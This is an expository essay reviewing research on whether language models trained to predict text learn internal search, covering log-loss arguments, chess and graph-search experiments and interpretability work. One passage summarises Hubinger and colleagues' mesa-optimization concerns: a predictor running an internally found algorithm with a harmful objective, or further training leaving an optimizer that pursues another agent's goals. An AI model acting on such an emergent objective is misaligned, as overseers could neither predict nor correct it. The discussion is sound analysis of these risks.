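So far, any valid find has counted, but the record contains a particular one. Let r be the share of q that the predictor gives to that find. The predictor's log loss is log₂(1/q) + log₂(1/r). If q is 2^−20 and the predictor considers 1,024 valid finds equally likely, it loses 20 bits for the difficulty of the problem and another 10 for not knowing which find the author reached. More computing time can reduce only the 20 bits, and reducing the 10 requires knowledge of the author, such as which methods they usually try first. If the predictor narrowed the choice to four equally likely finds, it would lose 2 bits instead of 10.

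Yudkowsky's essay has an example in which all the difficulty is of this second kind. A person who is asked to make up random words ends a string of nonsense with "mongo". Any nonsense would have been valid, so q is 1. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has read everything the person ever posted online and gives "mongo" a probability of 20 percent. Its loss on the word would be just 2.3 bits, and the only problem it would have had to solve is predicting the person.

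Authors also make mistakes. A predictor that assigned probability only to valid proofs would give a flawed draft like Masullo's a probability of zero, and its loss would be infinite. To predict well, it has to give some probability to the errors an author might make. The lower bound doesn't apply to invalid proofs, because they aren't hard to write.

A low q can therefore reflect a prediction that the author will fail, even if the predictor could have solved the problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case, in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Its continuation stated that there is no single solution, as a real article with that title might. When the researchers presented the text as a technical report from a particular research group, the model at least appeared to attempt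 a solution, but they could not tell whether this was its best attempt. Using a predictor to search therefore requires starting it on a record whose author would be likely to succeed.

### From computing to searching

The derivation concerns only how long the predictor runs and what probabilities it gives. In the worked example, the million tries happen outside the predictor, in the program that samples and checks. The predictor itself might just make a quick guess that is usually wrong.

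The claim that predictors must search is more plausible when q is close to 1, because a predictor with no stored answers must then do at least as much computing as the most efficient method of solving the problem. But that method may not be a search. Solving 1,000 linear equations with 1,000 unknowns by standard elimination takes about 330 million multiplications, while checking the solution takes only a million. The solution therefore meets the argument's requirement that a find take far more computing to produce than to check. Yet elimination removes one unknown after another and never produces a wrong candidate, so a predictor could use it to fill in the solution with near certainty without searching.

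Searching is provably unavoidable for a method that learns about a problem only from the scores of its own guesses, and Silva's results give the minimum number of guesses it must make. This minimum doesn't apply to a predictor, which reads the theorem or the program and can reason from its contents.

For problems like reversing a good hash function, trying candidates is the best approach anyone knows. If a predictor reliably gave the right string a high probability without a table or a leaked list, that would be strong evidence of either an internal search or an unknown weakness in the hash function.

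### From searching to having an objective

Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a predictor that searches is an optimizer only if an objective represented inside it guides the search. The program that samples proofs from the predictor and checks them clearly qualifies, since it searches through possible proofs and its objective is to find one that passes the checker. Anyone with a good predictor and a checker can therefore build an optimizer, even if the predictor is not one.

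A network that generated and tested proofs internally would arguably meet the definition too. But its objective might be only "this line follows from the last one", and it might drop that objective when the proof ended. That would fall well short of the real-world objectives that worry Hubinger and colleagues most. They assume that a system that searches will tend to have a coherent objective, but a footnote adds that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Evan Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and described the 2019 definition as very mechanistic.

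A predictor can search without adopting the objective of the search. When it predicts the moves in a chess game, it chooses probabilities to match what the players will do. To predict White's move, it may look for moves that help White, but on the next turn it has to look for moves that help Black. If its own objective were for White to win, it would predict Black's moves badly. When a weak player is going to blunder, it has to predict the blunder rather than the best move.

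Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues nevertheless expect competent predictors to be optimizers "in some capacity", for a different reason. A system that predicts tomorrow's posts on a forum can't model the whole world in equal detail, so it has to decide where to use its limited computing. They think practical predictors will need some planning or optimization to do this well. This search would be over what to compute next, and its objective would be accurate prediction. It could occur even in a predictor that never searched for a proof.

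They see two ways this could still go wrong. First, a predictor might save effort by searching for an algorithm that solves part of its task and then running it, and that algorithm could have a harmful objective of its own. An aligned agent would have a reason to avoid running such an algorithm, but a system that only outputs predictions would not. Second, people plan for the long term, so a predictor that models them well probably contains something that can do long-term planning, and further training could put it to another use.

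Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues give the example of a network that starts out predicting what a very helpful agent would write. Developers then train it further, rewarding helpful answers instead of accurate predictions. The network no longer needs a complete model of the agent, so this training might remove everything except the agent's core optimization process. The network would then choose its outputs to achieve the objective of the agent it used to predict. They also consider it plausible, though uncertain, that the network would remain a predictor and the training would only fix which kind of text it predicts.

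## What training on text rewards

Training pushes a network toward search only if searching lowers its loss on the training text. How much searching can lower that loss depends on the text's content and the order in which that content appears.

### Two primes and their product

The saving would be very large for Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors. Suppose each line of the list contains two random 512-bit primes, p and q, and their product. About one in 355 of the 2^511 numbers of that size is prime, which leaves roughly 2^502.5 primes. If a line gives p first, then q, then the product, even the best predictor has an average loss of about 502.5 bits on each prime, or 1,005 bits in total. The product adds no loss, because the predictor can multiply p by q.

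If the product comes first, a predictor with unlimited computing time loses about 1,004 bits on it, because p × q equals q × p and there are therefore half as many products as ordered pairs. The predictor then factors the product, loses 1 bit on which prime comes first, and loses nothing on the other prime. Its total is again 1,005 bits. The order of the parts never changes a perfect predictor's total loss.

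A predictor that can't factor loses about 502 bits on the first prime instead of 1. It gets the second by division, so its inability to factor costs it roughly 500 bits a line. (It may also lose up to 18 extra bits on the product, because it can't distinguish products of two primes from most other odd numbers of that size.)

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) ran a small version of this experiment in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, using primes below 100,000. They trained one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to read 100 million such lines forward and another to read them backward. A perfect predictor would have a loss of about 25.5 bits per line in either direction. The forward network's loss was 32 bits because it multiplied imperfectly, though it predicted the primes as well as possible. The backward network's loss was about 43 bits. It learned to divide almost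 perfectly, but it extracted less than 1 bit of information from the product about the first factor it had to predict.

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the difficulty of factoring. But an ordinary program can factor numbers this small in a fraction of a second by trying all 9,592 primes below 100,000. The network didn't learn to do this, even though the reward was large, a saving of about 12 bits on every line. Perhaps it couldn't fit that many divisions into its fixed number of steps per token, or perhaps training never found the method.

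### The order of ordinary text

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) proves that if one-way permutations exist, the order of the data affects the loss of fast predictors. A one-way permutation f is a one-way function that rearranges the strings of a given length, so no two have the same output. A fast predictor that reads a random n-bit string x and then f(x) has a total loss of about n bits. If it reads f(x) first, the extra loss exceeds any fixed multiple of log n once n is large enough. This guarantee is much weaker than a 500-bit penalty, because a function still counts as one-way if fast methods can reverse it very rarely.

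Ordinary records may give a result before or after the evidence or reasoning for it. In Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery, the author can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a predictor has to infer the name from the clues. Mathematicians usually state a theorem before its proof, so a predictor reads what the proof must establish before it reads the proof.

A network can learn more from the same data when the data is ordered so that it is harder to predict. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess games with the moves followed by the final position, and others with the position first. The second order is harder because the moves have to be inferred from the position, whereas the position follows mechanically from the moves. With enough computing power, the networks given the position first had a higher loss but learned more structure. They later did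 about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. With little computing power, the two orders gave the same results.

Some reorderings create much less training pressure. In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Tom Shlomi suggests that a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess if its training games listed the winner before the moves, because a user could then prompt it for a game that White wins. But the result is a win, a loss or a draw, so it carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. Knowing it can therefore lower a perfect predictor's total loss on a game's moves by at most 1.6 bits on average, so training would provide little pressure to learn what wins.

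Reading direction makes little difference to how well a language model predicts everyday prose. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that reading backward raised the loss of their 405-million-parameter network by 0.76 percent in English and 2.65 percent in French, though their smallest network did slightly better backward in English. They suggest that the forward advantage arises because languages evolve to be easy to learn in that direction, an explanation that doesn't involve search.

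### How little a search would save

Lists of factored products are rare. Suppose one page in a million contains such a line, and each page has 1,000 tokens. A network that learned to factor would save 500 bits once every billion tokens, or 0.0000005 bits per token on average. The English network in the reading experiment had a loss of about 4.2 bits per token, so reducing its loss on everything else by one part in eight million would have saved as much. A training run of ten trillion tokens would still include 10,000 of these lines, so their rarity doesn't make learning impossible, but they would compete with everything else the network could learn.

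Proofs and bug reports are more common, but most of their text can be predicted without search. During training, a network always receives the true text so far, whatever it predicted. Suppose a proof depends on a 20-bit hint and then takes 3,000 tokens to write out. A network that can't predict the hint loses 20 bits on it once. With the hint now in its input, it predicts the rest as well as a network that found the hint by searching. The English network lost about 20 bits on five ordinary tokens, but avoiding the same loss here might require searching through a million candidates.

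*ERPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models' own written reasoning. A model's next-token predictions are very uncertain at the few points where an argument could branch, and nearly certain during the routine steps in between.

### Searches that give no partial credit

Training may be unable to produce a search procedure even where one would lower the loss by many bits. Gradient descent, the usual training method, lowers the loss in many small steps, so it can build a complicated procedure only if unfinished versions already help.

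Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, studied a task where partial solutions don't help. They chose a random subset of positions in a string of d bits and trained a network to tell whether those positions contain an odd or an even number of 1s. The network was large enough to represent the right answer for any subset, but at around d = 30 it still did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

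Training fails because any two different subsets give the same answer on exactly half of all strings, so a guess with 29 of the 30 positions right scores no better than one with all of them wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the gradient's variance across possible subsets shrinks in proportion to 1/2^d. At d = 30 this factor is about one billionth, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct. A larger or deeper network doesn't avoid the problem.

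Other methods solve the task easily. Each example gives one linear equation about the subset, so Gaussian elimination usually finds the subset from a few dozen examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent can also learn such subsets in polynomial time if it uses small enough batches and starts from a specially prepared network, which ordinary training doesn't do.

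Reversing a hash is the extreme case. A network would need to generate strings, hash each one and compare the results with the target. If any of these parts is missing, the other two don't improve its predictions. Even with all three, testing a small fraction of the possible strings barely improves them, so gradient descent can't build the ability gradually.

Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on a search small enough to learn. The networks had to predict a row of 32 cells after four steps of Rule 30, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. With h hidden cells there are 2^h possible starting rows, and the best possible loss is h bits. The networks reached this loss, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with h. We would expect this growth if a network ran every possible starting row through the rule and dropped those that conflicted with the cells it had already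 read, though other methods might also produce it.

Here there were at most 32 candidates, and partial progress probably helped. After four steps a cell depends on only nine starting cells, so some final cells depend on just one hidden cell. A network that handles that cell correctly already has a lower loss. Training on text therefore rewards search mainly where the network has enough computation for the search and where doing part of it improves its predictions. Weighing a few plausible next steps in a proof meets these conditions much better than finding the proof's main idea from scratch.

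### Learning from finished work

A paper on Claude's August result about the zeta function could leave out the 650 ideas that failed. Such papers mostly show ideas that worked, so a network trained on them gets little practice in noticing that an approach has failed or in choosing what to try next.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when most training examples leave out the intermediate steps. The networks were trained to determine whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A quarter of the examples gave the running answer after every bit, and the rest gave only the final answer. After about ten million examples, a network that always wrote its most probable next token still did no better than chance.

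The network had learned the long method. When it sampled tokens from its own probabilities, it wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and got those cases right. When it always chose the most probable token, it stopped too early and failed. The first token of a long example is the running answer after one bit, while a short example contains only the final answer, which matches that token half the time. If a share s of the examples is long, the relative chances of continuing and stopping after a matching token are s and (1 − s)/2. Stopping is therefore more probable when s is below 1/3, which is about where the experiments showed a threshold.

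Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own outputs. Accuracy quickly rose to 100 percent. Long answers are always right, and short ones are right half the time. Suppose 25 percent of a model's answers are long. If we keep only the correct answers, the share of long ones rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375), or 40 percent. Training on those answers would already take the model past the threshold.

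This experiment is only indirect evidence about failed attempts, because its written steps always succeed. But a model trained to predict finished papers similarly learns to write the way they do, even if it would be right more often after a longer and messier attempt.

### Thinking before predicting

Several groups have trained models to write out reasoning before they predict ordinary text, which gives a model more steps than it has for a single token. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024), an early example, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write a short thought after every token, and rewarded thoughts that made the following text more probable.

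On average the thoughts barely improved the predictions. They helped most with difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem that applies or the start of the next step in a proof. Zelikman and colleagues conjecture that extra thought makes little or no difference for most online text. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 5.9 to 10.9 percent after training on technical web pages, but only to 8.1 percent after training on general web text.

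*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) took a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason and trained it to predict the text of competition mathematics problems and their solutions. The model reasoned at length about what came next and was rewarded only if its prediction matched the actual text. Tokens that were easy to predict were skipped. On the hardest held-out tokens, accuracy was 23.8 percent, compared with 20.4 percent for ordinary prediction. The gains were similar on the two easier sets, from 41.6 to 45.1 percent and from 29.5 to 33.6 percent.

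Reasoning made the model's predictions worse until it had learned how to use reasoning for this task. Before training with Dong and colleagues' method, the same model got only 1.4 percent of the hardest tokens right when it reasoned first. Ordinary next-token training on the same solutions cut the model's score on a separate set of mathematics questions from 51.2 to 10.7, whereas Dong and colleagues' method raised it to 56.3. Next-token training on finished solutions may have taught the model to write answers without working them out first.

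Matching the next token is a crude goal because a writer could have continued in several ways. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) calls next-token matching a pseudo-reward for this reason. A model might reason its way to a valid next step and get no reward because the writer took a different one. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the whole next segment instead of a single token.

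*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded reward that directly measures whether thinking helps prediction at a given point in a text. The reward for a thought is how much it lowers the log loss on the next token, compared with a slightly older version of the model that doesn't think first. A thought that raises the probability of the true token from 1/8 to 1/2 gets a reward of 2 bits, and one that makes the prediction worse gets a negative reward.

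After this training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 36.0 on a set of mathematics and science tests, compared with 30.9 after ordinary training on the same text. When both versions then went through the same further training, the lead shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the gains compound with later training. These test scores also don't measure how many bits the thoughts saved on ordinary text.

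Other work trains models to reason without writing out their thoughts. The final training stage of *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) turns a model that writes thoughts back into one that predicts the next token directly. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts Dong and colleagues' approach to networks that run the same layers several times on an internal state before each prediction, so the extra computation produces no text to read.

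These experiments suggest that thinking can improve predictions at some points in ordinary text. But in every case researchers added a reward for useful thinking, and in most they also let the model write out its thinking. The experiments therefore don't show that log loss alone would teach an ordinary network to search before it predicts.

### Replies to Yudkowsky

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that learning from human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, but he objected to the claim that a GPT's task is harder than being a human. Part of what a brain does is predict its sensory input, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that anyone could understand. For example, a friend of Kulveit's helped analyze the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs boson, which required a human brain to predict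 the combined results of enormous numbers of collisions. He thought that neither task has an upper limit, and that humans and GPTs differ in what data they predict and how they use limited resources.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant being an actual human, not doing every task we could ascribe to a brain, and that an actual human can't do what a GPT is trained to do. Kulveit replied that this still doesn't show which task is harder, since people would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 and GPT-4 would fail at living as a human. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number that its owner could never memorize, but that doesn't make the phone smarter.

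Kulveit is right that the comparison needs a level of performance for each task. But Yudkowsky answered that his essay was only meant to refute the argument from imitation, and one example of text that is harder to predict than to write is enough to do that.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted that GPTs are predictors and could eventually become much smarter than people. He was unsure whether a model does its most useful thinking while working out what a person would say, or through the human reasoning it predicts. We could test this by asking a model to forecast how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second method gives a better forecast, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people write down. Christiano considered the question empirical because he expected AI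 to transform the world well before models became good enough not to need those steps.

His distinction matters for finds because a model can copy only the steps that somebody wrote down. It can learn from published proofs how to carry out an argument, but those proofs contain much less about how mathematicians choose among failing ideas.

Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction means much. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move before choosing. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in one sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player with no skill can ignore the encrypted copy, move at random and still win a third of the time.

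Kulveit and others made the more general point that the lowest possible loss is weak evidence of what training will reach. People would benefit from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but this is almost no evidence of what people can do. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the essay depends only on the slope of the loss at a human level of ability, not on the minimum, and argued that getting smarter still lowers the loss at that level.

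That reply works for only some of Yudkowsky's examples. A network that understands chemistry a little better will predict the results sections of chemistry papers a little better, so gradient descent has a slope to follow even past the level of the chemists who wrote them. Hashes and large primes provide almost no such slope, even though predicting them perfectly would save hundreds of bits.

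## Whether networks trained to predict search results have learned to search

Gradient descent can improve a network's chess predictions gradually, which it can't do with hashes, because a network that judges tactics slightly better will predict good moves slightly better. Researchers can also run a chess program on any position to generate as many search results as they want, train a network to predict them, and then examine whether the network searches.

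### Predicting Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained Transformers to predict the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish. They took about 530 million positions from games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

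The networks had to predict each estimate from the position and the move. To play a game, a program ran the network on every legal move and picked the one with the best prediction. This comparison covered only the first move, so any foresight beyond it had to come from the network.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about ten times the opponent's score. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think the grandmaster label goes beyond the evidence. They point out that the same network was rated only 2299 against other programs, and that nobody has tested such networks at the slow pace of serious tournaments.

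The network was also much weaker than the search it had learned to predict. In a tournament between programs, it earned a rating of 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had labeled its training data earned 2711. With that gap, the network would be expected to score about 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish. On 10,000 puzzles that each required a whole sequence of correct moves, the network solved 95.4 percent and Stockfish solved 99.8 percent. Memorization can't explain the network's score, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data.

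Some of the network's failures have little to do with search. It receives only the current position, so it can't tell when a move will repeat an earlier position and cause a draw. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100 percent chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, so the network sometimes switched between winning plans. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move once the five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99 percent. The rating of 2895 includes this help from a real search.

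They also compared small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 percent of a smaller set of puzzles, while those with two or four layers solved far fewer. If each layer looked one move further ahead, we might expect 32 layers to do better than 16. But the deeper networks needed narrower layers to keep the total size the same, so this comparison doesn't settle whether each layer looks further ahead.

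### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Playing strength alone can't show whether a network looks ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports experiments that intervened on a network while it was choosing a move. The network came from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a network with a search program. The network gives each legal move a probability, and the search uses these probabilities to decide which lines of play to explore. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and studied the network alone.

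This network had learned by predicting the results of searches guided by an earlier network. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes this kind of training as building the results of a slow system into a fast one, and traces it to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. The improved network can then guide a new search, which produces better examples for the next round of training. After many rounds, a network's parameters can contain the results of far more searching than the network could do while choosing a move.

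One puzzle in the experiment has a three-move solution, counting both players' moves. White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether the network uses information about the rook's later move to h4 when it chooses the knight move.

Leela's network makes this testable because it keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them in 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the puzzle, and again on a slightly altered position in which the knight move was no longer good. They repeated the first run, but at one layer they replaced the numbers for a single square with those from the altered position. If the network then rated the knight move much lower, the original numbers must have contained information it needed.

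Across 22,500 puzzles, the network's choice of first move depended far more on the square where the third move would land than on most other squares. Replacing that square's numbers at layer 10 reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50 percent to 13 percent. Doing the same to the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle reduced it, on average, by the equivalent of a drop from 50 percent to 37 percent.

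They also found a component that often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Blocking this one connection reduced the correct move's probability from, say, 50 percent to 18 percent or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the third move's square from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent on a network with random parameters.

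These experiments show that the network's choice of a move depends on information about a particular later move, which is look-ahead in a narrow sense. They don't show how the network calculates that later move. Jenner and colleagues also looked only at the best line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. And they chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead, keeping only those that Leela solved and a smaller version didn't. In 83 percent of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the others.

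### Later work on Leela

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether Leela compares lines. He selected 609 puzzles with two about equally good solutions and interfered with the later moves of one. The network often became more likely to start the other, which suggests that it compares them. This is closer to search, though it covers only two lines of three moves. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh move in longer puzzles. The same component that Jenner and colleagues identified passed back information from the third, fifth or seventh move when the moves before it had a similar geometric pattern. Cruz concedes that he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

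Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network and identified the internal features that most affected the probability of each move. The features behind the two most probable moves overlapped by only 7 percent on average. The network seems to evaluate candidate moves in parallel, rather than one after another as a conventional search program does.

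In one position that Lin and colleagues analyzed, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a White pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7 percent. A program that tried the queen move and checked the result would have found checkmate with or without that pawn.

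Such misses are rare. The network solved 99.6 percent of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, and 97.0, 89.0, 77.6 and 70.7 percent of those with a checkmate in two, three, four and five moves, counting only the moves of the side giving checkmate. We would expect this decline from a network that looks only a few moves ahead. But longer combinations are also rarer in training and may require more correct moves in a row, so a network that doesn't look ahead at all could show a similar decline.

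Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela can compute the right move in an earlier layer and still output a different one. They applied the network's final step, which turns its internal numbers into move probabilities, to the numbers from earlier layers to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. Playing strength rose from 1117 to 2268 Elo points over the last three layers. But in 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first and the final output did not.

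The look-ahead signals were still present in these puzzles, but the late layers increasingly favored safe moves, and the correct moves were mostly sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. The search that produces Leela's training examples would not have taught the network these mistakes. When they ran that search on the puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1 percent of its effort to the correct move.

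Such a mistake also raises a predictor's log loss. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the network gave the correct move a probability of 5.8 percent, for a log loss of about 4.1 bits. The network could have avoided nearly all of these mistakes by using its second output, which estimates who is winning. In 97.0 percent of the puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move to which the network gave the highest probability.

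A program could therefore correct most of them by trying each move and checking the second output. Ruoss and colleagues had already found that Leela solved 88.6 percent of their puzzles when it played the network's most probable move, 95.9 percent when it relied on the estimates of who was winning, and 99.6 percent with a search of 400 simulations. If the network had already been doing the equivalent of that search internally, adding the search should have helped much less.

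More training helps only to a limited extent. Miłosz and colleagues had a Leela network play against itself without search and rewarded it for winning. Its accuracy on mate-in-four puzzles rose from 77 to 81 percent. In the puzzles it newly solved, the original network had already ranked the right move second or third. It solved no new puzzles in which the original network had given the right move a probability below about 5 percent. A comparison network trained only on puzzles improved the most at solving them but lost about 260 Elo points in ordinary play, so better puzzle scores are weak evidence of a better general search.

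### Unfamiliar boards

A chess search program can start from any position, since it needs only the rules and a way to evaluate the position at the end of each line. A network that relies on familiar patterns should do worse when the pieces start in unusual places. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested this with a network of about 270 million parameters trained to predict Stockfish's best move.

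In Chess960, a variant of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, the network made legal moves 99.36 percent of the time. In normal chess it ranked between levels 2 and 3 of a weakened Stockfish, but in Chess960 it fell below level 1. Its expected score against level 2, calculated from the ratings, dropped from about 66 percent to about 33 percent.

Against opponents on Lichess, the network's rating was about the same in both games (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings and patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts them too, whereas Stockfish calculates the same way from any starting position. In a test with up to 15 white knights, 90.2 percent of the network's moves were legal, but only 2 percent matched Stockfish's first choice.

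So the network had learned to apply the rules in almost any position, but much of its skill depended on the positions being normal. This is some evidence against an internal search, but it isn't conclusive, because a search also has to judge the positions it reaches. A network that searched well but misjudged unfamiliar positions would also have played worse.

### Finding paths in graphs

Chess combines many skills, so other researchers have used the simpler task of deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small Transformers on an effectively unlimited supply of these problems. With the right mix of examples, the networks learned to search.

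They did so in a way that suits a Transformer. The network tracks, for every point at once, which other points can be reached from it, whereas a conventional program would usually start at one point and follow the lines outward. Each layer combines these sets, so if A can reach B within four steps and B can reach C within four, the next layer can record that A reaches C within eight. The number of points covered can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

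As the graphs grew, training succeeded less often. Larger networks didn't solve this problem, and neither did letting the networks write out their search step by step. A network can therefore have enough layers for a search and still fail to learn it.

Training on examples that are too hard may even keep a network from learning to search. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proved that a simplified Transformer with L layers can handle graphs in which any two connected points are at most 3^L steps apart, or 27 steps for three layers. When most of the training graphs were within this limit, the network learned a correct method. Graphs beyond it pushed the network toward a crude rule based on how many connections each point has. When those graphs were removed from the training data, both the simplified and the standard Transformers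 learned the correct method.

If the same happened with text, a network would be least likely to learn to search from the results that are hardest to find, because it would have too few layers to carry out the search. This is speculative, because Ye and colleagues studied only one task.

Success on a graph problem doesn't always indicate search either. According to *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), networks became nearly perfect at judging whether a path exists between two points on a grid, but did poorly on graphs made of separate chains. The paper suggests that a network can learn something like coordinates for a grid's points. It could then use the coordinates to tell whether a path exists without tracing one.

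### What fits into a single pass

A Transformer runs each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another usually has to wait for a later layer. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a general version of this limit, showing that a fixed-depth circuit can compute anything that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision computes in a single pass. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so such a network probably can't do it for an arbitrary number of steps.

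The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out any particular ability on a board of 64 squares. For chess, the amount of information a network can hold is a more practical limit. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 27,000 lines three moves deep and 22 billion seven moves deep. Leela's network passes 49,152 numbers from each layer to the next (768 for each square). It can't represent every seven-move line separately, so if it looks that far ahead, it has to concentrate on a few promising ones.

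A model can add sequential steps to a calculation for as long as it keeps writing, because each token it writes becomes part of its input and passes through all the layers again. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can run up to a million layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that Transformers can solve every problem in P if the number of written tokens can grow as a power of the input's length.

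Reading a long text doesn't have the same effect. Suppose a network is predicting the last line of a published proof. A result it computed at layer 10 while reading an earlier line is available only from layer 11 upward, so the chain of calculations can't be longer than the number of layers. More text lets the network do more in parallel, but only results the author wrote down can re-enter at the first layer. Records usually leave out failed attempts, so they help least at the points where the author had to search.

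A predictor would therefore need a wide but shallow search to find the main idea of such a proof in a single pass. A search with thousands of dependent steps would have to take place in text that the model writes before predicting, as in the experiments with reasoning models. Networks that run the same layers repeatedly are an exception, because they can take more steps without writing anything.

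Search is easier to notice in written reasoning, which people can read, although it may omit some of what influenced the answer. To detect look-ahead inside Leela, researchers had to interfere with the network square by square, and they already knew which moves to look for.

### Planning that training rewards directly

Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies, one by Thomas Bush and colleagues and one by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, that found planning inside networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. These networks had no search program attached, so the studies show that training can give a network a planning procedure that nobody designed.

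The Sokoban networks are weaker evidence about predictors because they learned from rewards for solving levels. A plan that gets the boxes onto the right squares raises the reward even if no person would have played that way. A predictor lowers its log loss only by matching what somebody did, and it can often do that by learning the player's habits. The Sokoban networks are also recurrent, reusing the same layers many times, so they can take more sequential steps than a Transformer of the same depth.

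Training a network only to predict can create internal structure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI agents, describes Othello-GPT, a small network that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal numbers, and when they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited one. But the legality of a move depends only on the current board, so looking ahead would not have improved the network's predictions.

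### Planning a rhyme

Planning helps a language model a little when it writes rhyming verse, because a line is easier to write if its last word is already chosen. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model already represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this evidence that the model tries out alternatives before acting, in a limited way.

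Claude 3.5 Haiku had to represent a few candidates and write toward one of them, but it didn't have to work through long chains of consequences. It had also been trained further after learning to predict text, so the result doesn't show that it learned to plan from prediction alone.

Two papers from 2026 looked for similar planning in models that anyone can download. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 of them, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It distinguishes between forming a representation of a later word and using that representation to choose the words before it. It reports evidence of both, for rhymes and for answers to questions.

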